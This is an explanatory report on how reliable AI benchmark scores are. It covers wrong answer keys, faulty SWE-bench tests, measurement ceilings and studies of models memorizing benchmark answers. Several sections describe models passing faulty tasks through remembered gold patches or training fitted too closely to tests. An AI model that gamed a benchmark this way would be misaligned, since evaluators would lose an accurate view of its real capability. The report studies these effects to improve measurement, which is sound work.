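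Later models have improved on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus answered 85% of these questions correctly, compared with about 76% for GPT-4. That score excludes the essays, where Martínez had found GPT-4 weakest. Stanford HAI now tracks purpose-built legal tests such as LegalBench and CaseLaw.

### Whether an exam for people works for machines

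Even a fair percentile doesn't establish what an exam result implies about untested skills. A bar exam can't test some of the skills a lawyer needs, such as interviewing a nervous client, noticing that a document is missing or keeping track of a case for a year. Licensing bodies accept this because, among people, performance on the tested skills is some evidence of ability in the untested ones. Most candidates have also completed a law degree, and states check their character separately, so licensing doesn't depend on the exam alone.

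Suppose the correlation between exam scores and the untested skills is 0.6 among candidates. Candidates who score one standard deviation above average on the exam will then be, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above average on the untested skills. This correlation describes people who learned law in broadly similar ways. A language model learned from far more text and has never had a client, so there is no reason to expect the same relationship to hold for it.

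Exam designers already check for a milder version of this problem by comparing how groups of equal overall ability do on each question. For instance, if a question on a law exam is much harder for non-native speakers than for native speakers of the same ability, it may be testing vocabulary instead of law. The differences between people and models are likely to be far greater than those between groups of people.

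A person who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly read a clock, but this inference fails for models. In March 2026, when top models were already beating the experts on GPQA, the best model on ClockBench read only about half of its analogue clocks correctly, according to Stanford HAI, while people read about 90% correctly. When models got the time wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

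A reasonable reply is that equal performance is still informative, however the system achieved it. A model that writes a sound essay about an unfamiliar set of facts has shown that it can write such essays. If part of a job consists of the same task, the result applies directly to that part, whether or not it correlates with other abilities. Critics who call an exam meaningless only after a machine has passed it also seem to be changing their standard, unless they can name a skill that the exam leaves out and the machine lacks.

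The reply is convincing for the skills an exam samples, if the grading is sound and the questions are new to the model. It is much weaker for the rest of the job. In medicine, for example, high exam scores have not reliably led to better help for patients. Researchers could fill this gap in the evidence by testing whether models with higher exam scores also do better legal work, much as exam designers do for people. A correlation among models would be a much better basis for predictions about the next model than a correlation among law graduates.

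## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

An exam result is informative only if the grading is sound, and large benchmarks almost always contain some faulty items. A grader can reject a right answer because the model wrote "$7.00" instead of "$7", or accept a faulty patch because the tests don't cover the part of the program it broke. A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, because it marks the correct option wrong and an incorrect option right.

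### How grading errors change a score

Let t be the share of items that a model truly solves, r the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The model's score is then

s = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)w

Suppose a benchmark rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. If both are 5%, a model that truly solves 40% of the items scores 41%, and one that truly solves 90% scores 86%. Weak models benefit more from the errors because they give more wrong answers that can be accepted and fewer right answers that can be rejected. The errors multiply every gain by 1 − r − w, so the true gain of 50 points shrinks to 45.

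Grading errors that affect all models equally make progress look smaller than it is. Grading errors can make progress look larger only if newer models pass more of the faulty items than older ones, perhaps by guessing what a badly written test requires or by memorizing the published answer.

### How response patterns reveal bad questions

Checking every question by hand would take specialists in dozens of subjects. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' results to decide which questions people should check first. Its data are right-or-wrong marks for 40 to 91 models on each of nine text benchmarks, whose subjects include school mathematics, medicine and Thai-language exams.

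Their method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, as people implicitly do when they summarize a model with one average score. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − z), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capable models have a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. If strong models are marked wrong on a question and weak models are marked right, the answer key may be wrong.

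For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the questions by their average correlation with the other questions and gave the 50 most suspicious to expert reviewers. In the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. The 84% is not the benchmark's overall error rate, because the method selected those 50 as the questions most likely to be flawed.

Estimating an error rate requires reviewing all the questions or a representative sample. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 questions to be ambiguous or incorrectly answered in the key. Using the new method, an expert found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%.

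Some flaws are plain mistakes. In an econometrics question from MMLU, the answer marked correct defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables", the reverse of what the word means. In a Thai grammar question, scanning software probably misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options.

Grading programs can cause more errors than answer keys do. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions and checked the results by hand. About 30 questions were invalid. The grading program was at fault in roughly 28 of those, as with the "$7.00" answer, and only about two had ambiguous wording or a wrong key. Repairing the program would fix most of these without changing the questions.

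Even a modest error rate can greatly change a ranking when models' scores are close. After the earlier reviewers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place.

The method can miss faulty questions because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. It can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

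### Whether GPQA's answer key is right

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a more flexible version of this approach to seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for human exams, that estimates test-takers' ability and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel gave almost 21,000 items to 114 models and described the chance that a model's answer matches the key as

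P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is again ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The parameter c is the lowest possible chance of matching the key, roughly the success rate of blind guessing, and d is the highest, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models increasingly disagree with it, and a d near 0 may fit better. Land and Bikel fitted each question with d = 0 and with d = 1, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better.

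The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items that were not flagged. It made those judgements after reading other models' arguments, so it may have repeated the errors of the models whose answers led to the flags. Most of the flagged items came from tests in which a model judges which response to a request is better. The method flagged fewer than 1% of the items on the multiple-choice mathematics tests.

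Land and Bikel's audit flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they examined, or 3.6%. They counted all six as false alarms, but they had assumed that GPQA's answer key was right because checking it would have taken specialists, so their audit can't confirm the key.

A tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern as a wrong key. Weak models that guess blindly will pick the right option a quarter of the time. Somewhat stronger models may do worse because they have just enough knowledge to pick the tempting one. In one flagged question, the task is to find the molecule with a particular kind of threefold symmetry. The keyed answer is a large molecule of fused rings, while the models that disagreed mostly chose triisopropyl borate. The response data can't show which answer is right, so a chemist would have to decide.

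If all six keys were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 96.4% on those 165 questions. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the full set, which would then be about the highest score that correct answers could earn.

High scores are evidence that most of the answer key is right. GPT-6 Astra's answers match about 191 of the 198 in the key. If many of the keyed answers were wrong, the model could score this high only by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having memorized the key.

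### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

The answers in Humanity's Last Exam are less reliable, at least in some subjects. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research assistants, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own literature-search program and independent experts. According to Ríos, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

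The exam's review process made such errors likely. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, later checked a similar group of questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore seems to come from how reviewers count disputed answers.

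These rates probably don't apply to the whole exam. Thirty percent of 321 is about 96 questions, or 4.5% of the 2,158 text-only questions. If the rest were sound, a perfect solver could score about 95%. If 30% of the answers on the entire exam were wrong, the limit would be about 70%, yet Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Most of the questions need a written answer, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by luck. But Fable 5.2 had tools, and if those included web search, it might have found some published answers.

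### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A faulty test in a software benchmark is harder to spot than a wrong letter in an answer key, because reviewers have to understand the code, the issue and every patch that might reasonably solve it. In early 2026 OpenAI suspected that faulty tests were lowering scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

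The results of its investigation are in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February. OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

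- **Overly strict tests (49 tasks):** these reject working patches because of details that the issue never specified.
- **Tests of unstated behaviour (26 tasks):** these check for features or fixes that the issue doesn't mention.
- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has an overly strict test. In the issue, a user asked for pylint's diagram tool, pyreverse, to use type hints, which are notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the original change wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams as the user asked and still fail, because the test file crashes when it can't find `get_annotation`.

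The tests for one SymPy task check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it left out the answer zero when a was a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others reported in separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the model receives only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

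In June 2025, Brand and Denain of Epoch AI had estimated a much lower share of faulty tasks, 5% to 10%. They started with 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They then applied that rate to about 80 tasks that no model had solved, which gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole set. Also including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

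OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the set. This share is higher than Brand and Denain's partly because OpenAI treated more tasks as suspicious. If 35% of its 138 suspicious tasks had been faulty, as in Brand and Denain's review, the total would have been 48, or just under 10% of the set. The rest of the difference arises because OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 59% of the tasks they examined. Looser standards are unlikely to explain that higher rate, since Brand and Denain deliberately counted borderline tasks as invalid. OpenAI had six or more engineers review each task, and they probably caught faults that Brand and Denain's smaller team missed.

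OpenAI's count leaves out most tests that are too lenient, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and a lenient test makes a task easier to pass. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests can't be rejecting every reasonable patch, but some of those tests may accept patches that don't work.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July it had also audited Pro's 731 public tasks, this time checking for lenient tests as well. An automated filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original code, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. The audit classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, as broken.

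Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before reading the automated analysis. The engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro."

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested change. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faulty tasks could be higher.

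Both audits found the same underlying problem. Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, and had no reason to make the tests accept every other valid solution.

### Scores above the measurement ceiling

The measurement ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score that a sound solver could expect, given the faulty items. If a share f of the tasks is faulty and a sound solver passes a share g of those, the ceiling is

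C = (1 − f) + f × g

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro. Both scores exceed the simplest estimates of the ceiling, 83.6% for Verified and about 70% for Pro, which assume that no model can pass a faulty task (g = 0). The table shows the minimum number of faulty tasks each model must have passed, assuming it solved every sound one. For Pro, it uses both the lower and higher counts of faulty tasks.

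| | Verified | Pro, agents' count | Pro, engineers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no faulty task can be passed | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks passed | About 470 | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest faulty tasks passed | 52 (63%) | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |

One explanation is that many faulty tasks are hard but not impossible. OpenAI chose the 138 Verified tasks because o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A model that follows a project's conventions more closely might pass them regularly. The reviewers may also have marked some sound tasks as faulty, though the rechecks should have limited this.

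Models can also guess unstated requirements. The pylint test imports `get_visibility` from the same file as `get_annotation`. If `get_visibility` was already there, a model that followed the project's naming style might well call its new function `get_annotation`. Guessing well is useful to a programmer, but it isn't quite the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Guessing is also less likely to help with the SymPy task, where the model would have to fix two more unmentioned faults.

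Lenient tests could explain much of the excess on Pro. If Mythos 5 passed every task whose main fault was a lenient test, that would account for about 30 of the 56 faulty tasks it must have passed by the agents' count, or 69 of the 105 by the engineers' count. It must still have passed at least 26 or 36 others, depending on the count, that had overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. Lenient tests explain little of the excess on Verified, because at least 45 of the 52 faulty tasks there had tests that were overly strict or checked unstated behaviour.

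Memory is the most troubling explanation, because a model that remembers the gold patch knows the requirements the issue leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible, and a separate test showed that leading models could reproduce details of some tasks and gold patches. Memory probably explains part of the excess on Verified, where models passed at least 63% of the faulty tasks, but it can't be distinguished from good guesses by the scores alone.

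Wrong answer keys can help detect memorization, because a capable model has little reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with 78% of the preference-test labels their method had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with about 38%. The cause might be exposure to the benchmark data or training aimed too closely at such tests, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

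Faulty tests do not cast doubt on the early gains on Verified, because the rise from 4.4% to 71.7% lies well below even the strictest ceiling. The later rise from 80.9% to 93.9%, or 65 more tasks, is harder to interpret. If Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, passed 31 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, at least 21 of the 65 additional tasks would be faulty. About a third of the gain would then reflect guessing, memory or persistence with badly specified work.

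### Remedies and their costs

Careful review by people is the most direct remedy, but it is slow. OpenAI's audit of Verified required at least 828 reviews (138 tasks with six engineers each), and its audit of Pro required 1,430. Models can do a first pass with much less human labor. In the GSM8K review by Truong and colleagues, 98% of the questions that o1 flagged as invalid were invalid. That figure doesn't measure how many bad questions o1 missed, and a model may miss the same mistakes as the models being tested.

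Benchmark makers can delete faulty items once they find them. This can bias the results if they examine only items that a particular model failed, as OpenAI did with o3. Deleting the faulty ones among these raises the scores of that model and others like it, while tests that are too lenient stay in place.

Correcting the items avoids some of this bias. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After such a correction, old and new scores are comparable only if someone reruns the older models, some of which may no longer be available.

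OpenAI now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. The developers can make each task's description and tests agree from the start, and keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that models have seen them. But writing the tasks takes a lot of expert time, and outsiders can't check the quality of a private benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but didn't say how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

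In the November article *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. He proposes that every score come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. He also proposes that developers report a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

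Neither of OpenAI's audits meets this standard. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not each task's label. With those labels, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could calculate its score on the 418 Verified tasks that OpenAI did not class as faulty. That would show whether the model reached 93.9% by solving nearly all the sound tasks or by passing an unusual number of faulty ones.

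Publishing more about a test also makes it easier to train for. A list of the function names that hidden tests require would let a developer raise its model's score without improving the model. The added risk is small for Verified, whose tests and gold patches are already public, but larger for private sets such as the held-out part of SWE-bench Pro. For those, the makers could have independent reviewers check the tasks and publish the error rate and both scores, while keeping the tasks and their hidden requirements private.

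## How much of the gain comes from having seen the answers

A model that remembers how programmers fixed a bug can pass tests that check details the issue never mentions. Answers can reach a model in four ways:

- The training data contain the item itself, such as an issue and its gold patch.
- The training data contain related material that gives the answer away. Release notes list what changed in each version of a program, and a project's current code includes the fixes for many of its old bugs.
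- Developers train the model on many tasks of the same form, such as thousands of other repairs, without using any benchmark item.
- The answer is within reach during the test. Some copies of the projects used for SWE-bench, for example, still included the later history that Epoch AI deletes.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) traces the discovery of this last leak to a report on SWE-bench's GitHub page. Exposure during training is harder to rule out, because the developers of leading models rarely publish their training data.

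Models have very likely seen SWE-bench answers in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a public dataset for training models that contains code up to September 2023, and found all 12 of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the gold patches (the reference fixes).

### Testing what models remember

In February 2026 OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview remembered the Verified tasks. GPT-5 asked the questions. It was given each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied, adapting its approach along the way. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

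All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini supplied the new validation rule and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted word for word a code comment that the gold patch deleted. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its patch also covered a missing password, which the hint didn't mention but the gold patch includes.

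OpenAI published examples like these but did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) estimated that share. Human experts split each issue into pieces of information and questioned the model in rounds, revealing the pieces from broad to specific. The model saw none of the project's code. After each round, the experts checked its reply for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks and recalled patch or test content on more than 18%.

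The 18% is stronger evidence than the 65%, which apparently also includes cases where a model named the right file or function. Anyone who knows Django's layout could often work out the file or function from the issue.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best score was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. The 53% suggests that much of the 76% comes from ordinary knowledge of well-known projects and from clues in the issues. The 23-point gap is too large to be luck, but it could reflect either memory of particular issues or closer familiarity with the 12 projects in SWE-bench.

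In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again, without telling them the functions' names or inputs. On SWE-bench, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

### Remembering a fix and using it

A model that can recall a fix may still solve the task by working it out, just as someone who has read the solution to a puzzle may later solve it without thinking of what they read. To show that memory produced a particular solution, researchers need evidence from the attempt itself.

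In one example from OpenAI, the hidden tests for a Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2", and then implemented it. The model clearly used knowledge from outside the task, probably from Django's release notes.

Song looked for evidence of memorization by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve each of nine Verified tasks in five separate sessions. On two of the Django tasks that OpenAI had used as examples, the model wrote the same patch all five times, without analyzing the problem first. The patches also fitted the project's code, although the model had not been shown it. Memorization is the most likely explanation, though a very short fix may have only one natural form.

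Claude Opus 4.5 had quoted the deleted comment from a third task. On that task, Opus 4.6 began by analysing the problem and wrote a different patch each time, none of them close to the gold patch. Opus 4.6 is a different model and may not have remembered the comment. But the result is a reason not to assume that models solve a task from memory whenever one of them can recall it.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch among the ten best submissions to the Verified leaderboard. All ten failed 30 tasks whose fixes were probably in their models' training data, most often because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes were probably not in that data. Having seen the fix is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a task.

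### Scores without the exposed tasks

A more direct way to measure the effect is to remove the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen and recalculate its score. Wu and colleagues' program, BenchChecker, does this in two steps.

The first step tests whether a project was in the training data. BenchChecker picks pieces of code that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the code before it. The model sees the beginning of each piece and has to supply the word. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability P₀. The chance of its getting k or more right in n independent attempts is

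p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With P₀ at 0.1, for example, 20 successes in 100 attempts would happen only about 0.2% of the time. (The program also gives extra weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

The second step compares the gold patch with the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. If that code still contains the fix, the task counts as contaminated. When the comparison is unclear, BenchChecker puts the later code into the old version and runs the tests. Wu and colleagues checked the method on models with known training data. For one, StarCoder2, it caught 98% of the contaminated Verified tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

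The table compares scores before and after the removal, using each model's best leaderboard submission as of October 2025. The percentages come from Wu and colleagues' task counts.

| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (of 132) | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (of 129) | 13.9 points |
| o1 | September 2024 | 64.6% | 55.0% (of 129) | 9.6 points |
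| o3 | April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% (of 141) | 9.3 points |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (of 174) | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (of 149) | 7.4 points |

Every model scores lower on the remaining tasks, but the gain between models doesn't shrink. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed scored 56 points higher than GPT-4 on all the tasks and 62 points higher on the remaining ones. The comparison is rough because the models have different training cutoffs, so their remaining tasks differ somewhat. Still, if most of the rise had come from memory of the fixes, the gain on the remaining tasks should have been much smaller.

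Wu and colleagues express the drops as a share of the original score, which gives 42.5% for GPT-4 and between 5.2% and 11.8% for the ten best submissions. They take the smaller drops as a sign that newer models generalise better. The improvement is less marked in points, since GPT-4 and o3 both lost about nine, but GPT-4 started from a much lower score.

Part of each drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder. For Doubao-Seed and the Claude 4 models, tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour make up 15% of the remaining set but only 9% of the full one. Claude 4 Sonnet with the OpenHands scaffold fell from 70.4% to 62.1%, a relative drop of 11.8%. If the remaining set had the full set's mix of difficulty, the second score would be 65.1%, and the drop would be 5.3 points instead of 8.3. Doubao-Seed's drop would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.2. With 174 tasks, chance alone moves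 these differences by about three points.

The drops look much larger on tasks of one to four hours, where all ten submissions lost at least 20% of their score. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. That may be true, but only 21 to 25 of these tasks remained for each model. The OpenHands submission solved 14 of the original 42. At that rate it would have solved about eight of the remaining 25, but it solved six, and a difference of two tasks is weak evidence for a trend.

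BenchChecker could also understate the effect. It looks for the fix in the project's code, so it misses leaks through issue discussions and other text.

### Disguising the projects

Chen and colleagues kept all the tasks but changed how they were presented to the model. They rewrote the issues, reordered the code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behavior. They also renamed the project's files and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same, and the researchers translated each model's patch back into the original names before grading it.

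Scores on Verified fell from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell further, by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

Most of the drop in scores came from changing the names. Rewriting the issues alone lowered scores by zero to two points, so recognising the wording can't have contributed much to them. In one Django task, a model took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, yet submitted the same patch both times. It was evidently familiar with Django, as an experienced Django programmer would be, which is an advantage on this benchmark but isn't the same as remembering the answer.

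The disguise might make any project harder to work on. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after the model's release, and it scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This weakly supports their view that familiarity explains the drop on Verified. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its score on Verified, but the same proportional loss on the newer issues would be only about four points, roughly the standard error for 110 tasks.

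The two studies suggest that familiarity with the projects and their fixes added between one and eleven points to most of these models' scores on Verified. Neither study covers the models that passed 90% in 2026. OpenAI argued in February that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark during training. Its examples make this plausible for gains near the top of the scale, where some of the remaining tasks require unstated details, but it did not measure how much of the gain came from exposure.

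### The gap between Verified and Pro

Some commentators treat the drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro as a measure of memorization. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro's public tasks, a drop of about 15 points. OpenAI's 15-turn test also found fewer and milder signs of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch for a Pro task.

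But Pro's tasks are also much harder, and difficulty alone can produce a far larger gap. In Wu and colleagues' data, Doubao-Seed solved 87% of the Verified tasks rated under 15 minutes and 45% of those rated one to four hours, a 42-point difference within the same benchmark. Pro also has a larger share of faulty tasks, which lowers the highest score a model can reach.

The gap has also narrowed quickly. In autumn 2025 the best scores were about 79% on Verified and 44% on Pro, 35 points apart. If the gap mainly reflected memory of Verified, there would be no obvious reason for it to shrink as models improved. But it could also have shrunk because developers trained on Pro's public tasks, which have been online since September 2025, or on similar ones.

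Comparing scores on Pro's public tasks with scores on its private held-out tasks would be fairer, because it would hold difficulty roughly constant.

### Rewritten questions

Researchers can also write new versions of old questions. A model should do equally well on both if it has learned the method, and worse on the new ones if it remembers the answer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for mathematics. A language model turned each problem into a template with changeable numbers and names, and wrote a program that calculates the answer. The researchers could then produce any number of new versions with reliable answers. They tested 16 models, mostly from 2025.

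| Question set | Original questions | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (US mathematics competition) | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.1 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME exams, and the loss was twice as large for the exam that had been public for longer. Experts checked all 120 new AIME questions and found no errors, but some may be harder than the originals, which would also lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the version with 12 corners, which has more cases to work through. Cheng and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the same procedure barely changed scores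 on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard.

Models averaged almost the same score on the 871 new versions of GPQA Diamond questions as on the 198 originals. No model lost more than 2.3 points, not even MiniMax M2, which had lost 29 on AIME 2024. This is the best available evidence that memorized answers did not greatly inflate GPQA scores, at least for models scoring up to about 87%.

No program can calculate the answers to most GPQA questions, so language models checked the answers to the new ones. These models are more likely to approve a question if they can solve it, which could have made the new set easier and hidden a drop in scores. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't use the GPQA result as a test of familiarity.

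### Private benchmarks and screened training data

If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks saturate, private benchmarks should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text benchmarks, using an index of how tightly the top models' scores cluster. If s₁ is the best score, sₖ is the k-th best and n is the number of questions, the index is

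S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − sₖ) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)] / √n )

R is the gap between the two scores divided by a deliberately high estimate of the gap's standard error. The formula counts n questions as only √n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. S is close to 1 when the top models can't be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues mainly used the top five models but also tried the top three. For the three best GPQA Diamond scores at Artificial Analysis, which range from 95.3% to 96.3%, S is about 0.98.

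By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and private ones were about as saturated as public ones. However, only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The index also measures how saturated a benchmark is now, not how quickly it got there. The result therefore gives only modest support to the view that models can saturate a benchmark without seeing its answers.

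Developers can also screen their training data for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check covers only the tasks a team adds, not the web text and code the underlying model learned from. It also isn't meant to exclude training tasks that merely have the same form as the benchmark's.

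### Training on the test task

Practising tasks of the same form is legitimate. Students work through past papers, and a developer that wants a model to repair software will naturally train it on repairs. But *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that practice can still distort comparisons. If one student has practised for months and another has never seen the format, the difference in their marks partly measures practice.

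To offset differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model further on the same set of relevant examples before testing it. This would let unprepared models catch up with those already trained on similar material, which would gain little from the extra training.

On MMLU, the older text-only exam, newer models scored higher than older models trained with the same amount of computation, so they seemed to use it better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that when old and new models were equally prepared, both followed the same relationship between training computation and accuracy. The newer models' advantage had therefore come from preparation. Models trained with more computation still scored higher.

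Some abilities, called emergent, seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, for example, small models scored near chance, and accuracy rose sharply among larger ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same preparation, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes, and most such jumps largely disappeared. The small models had apparently scored poorly more because they lacked practice with the task than because they couldn't learn it.

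Nobody has published the same adjustment for the leading models on SWE-bench, and outsiders can't freely retrain most of those models. Whether practice inflates a SWE-bench score also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Training on thousands of repairs may make a model better at repairs, which is what its users want, but it also makes the score a poorer guide to how the model would do on other kinds of work.

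Practice and leaked answers may distort scores without changing which model scores highest. If all developers prepare their models about equally, every score rises and the order stays much the same. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt has studied where benchmarks went wrong and why they drove progress anyway.

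Wu and colleagues list 15 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with scores on Verified from 15.8% to 78.8%. Removing the contaminated tasks lowers every score but leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, which were adjacent, swap places.

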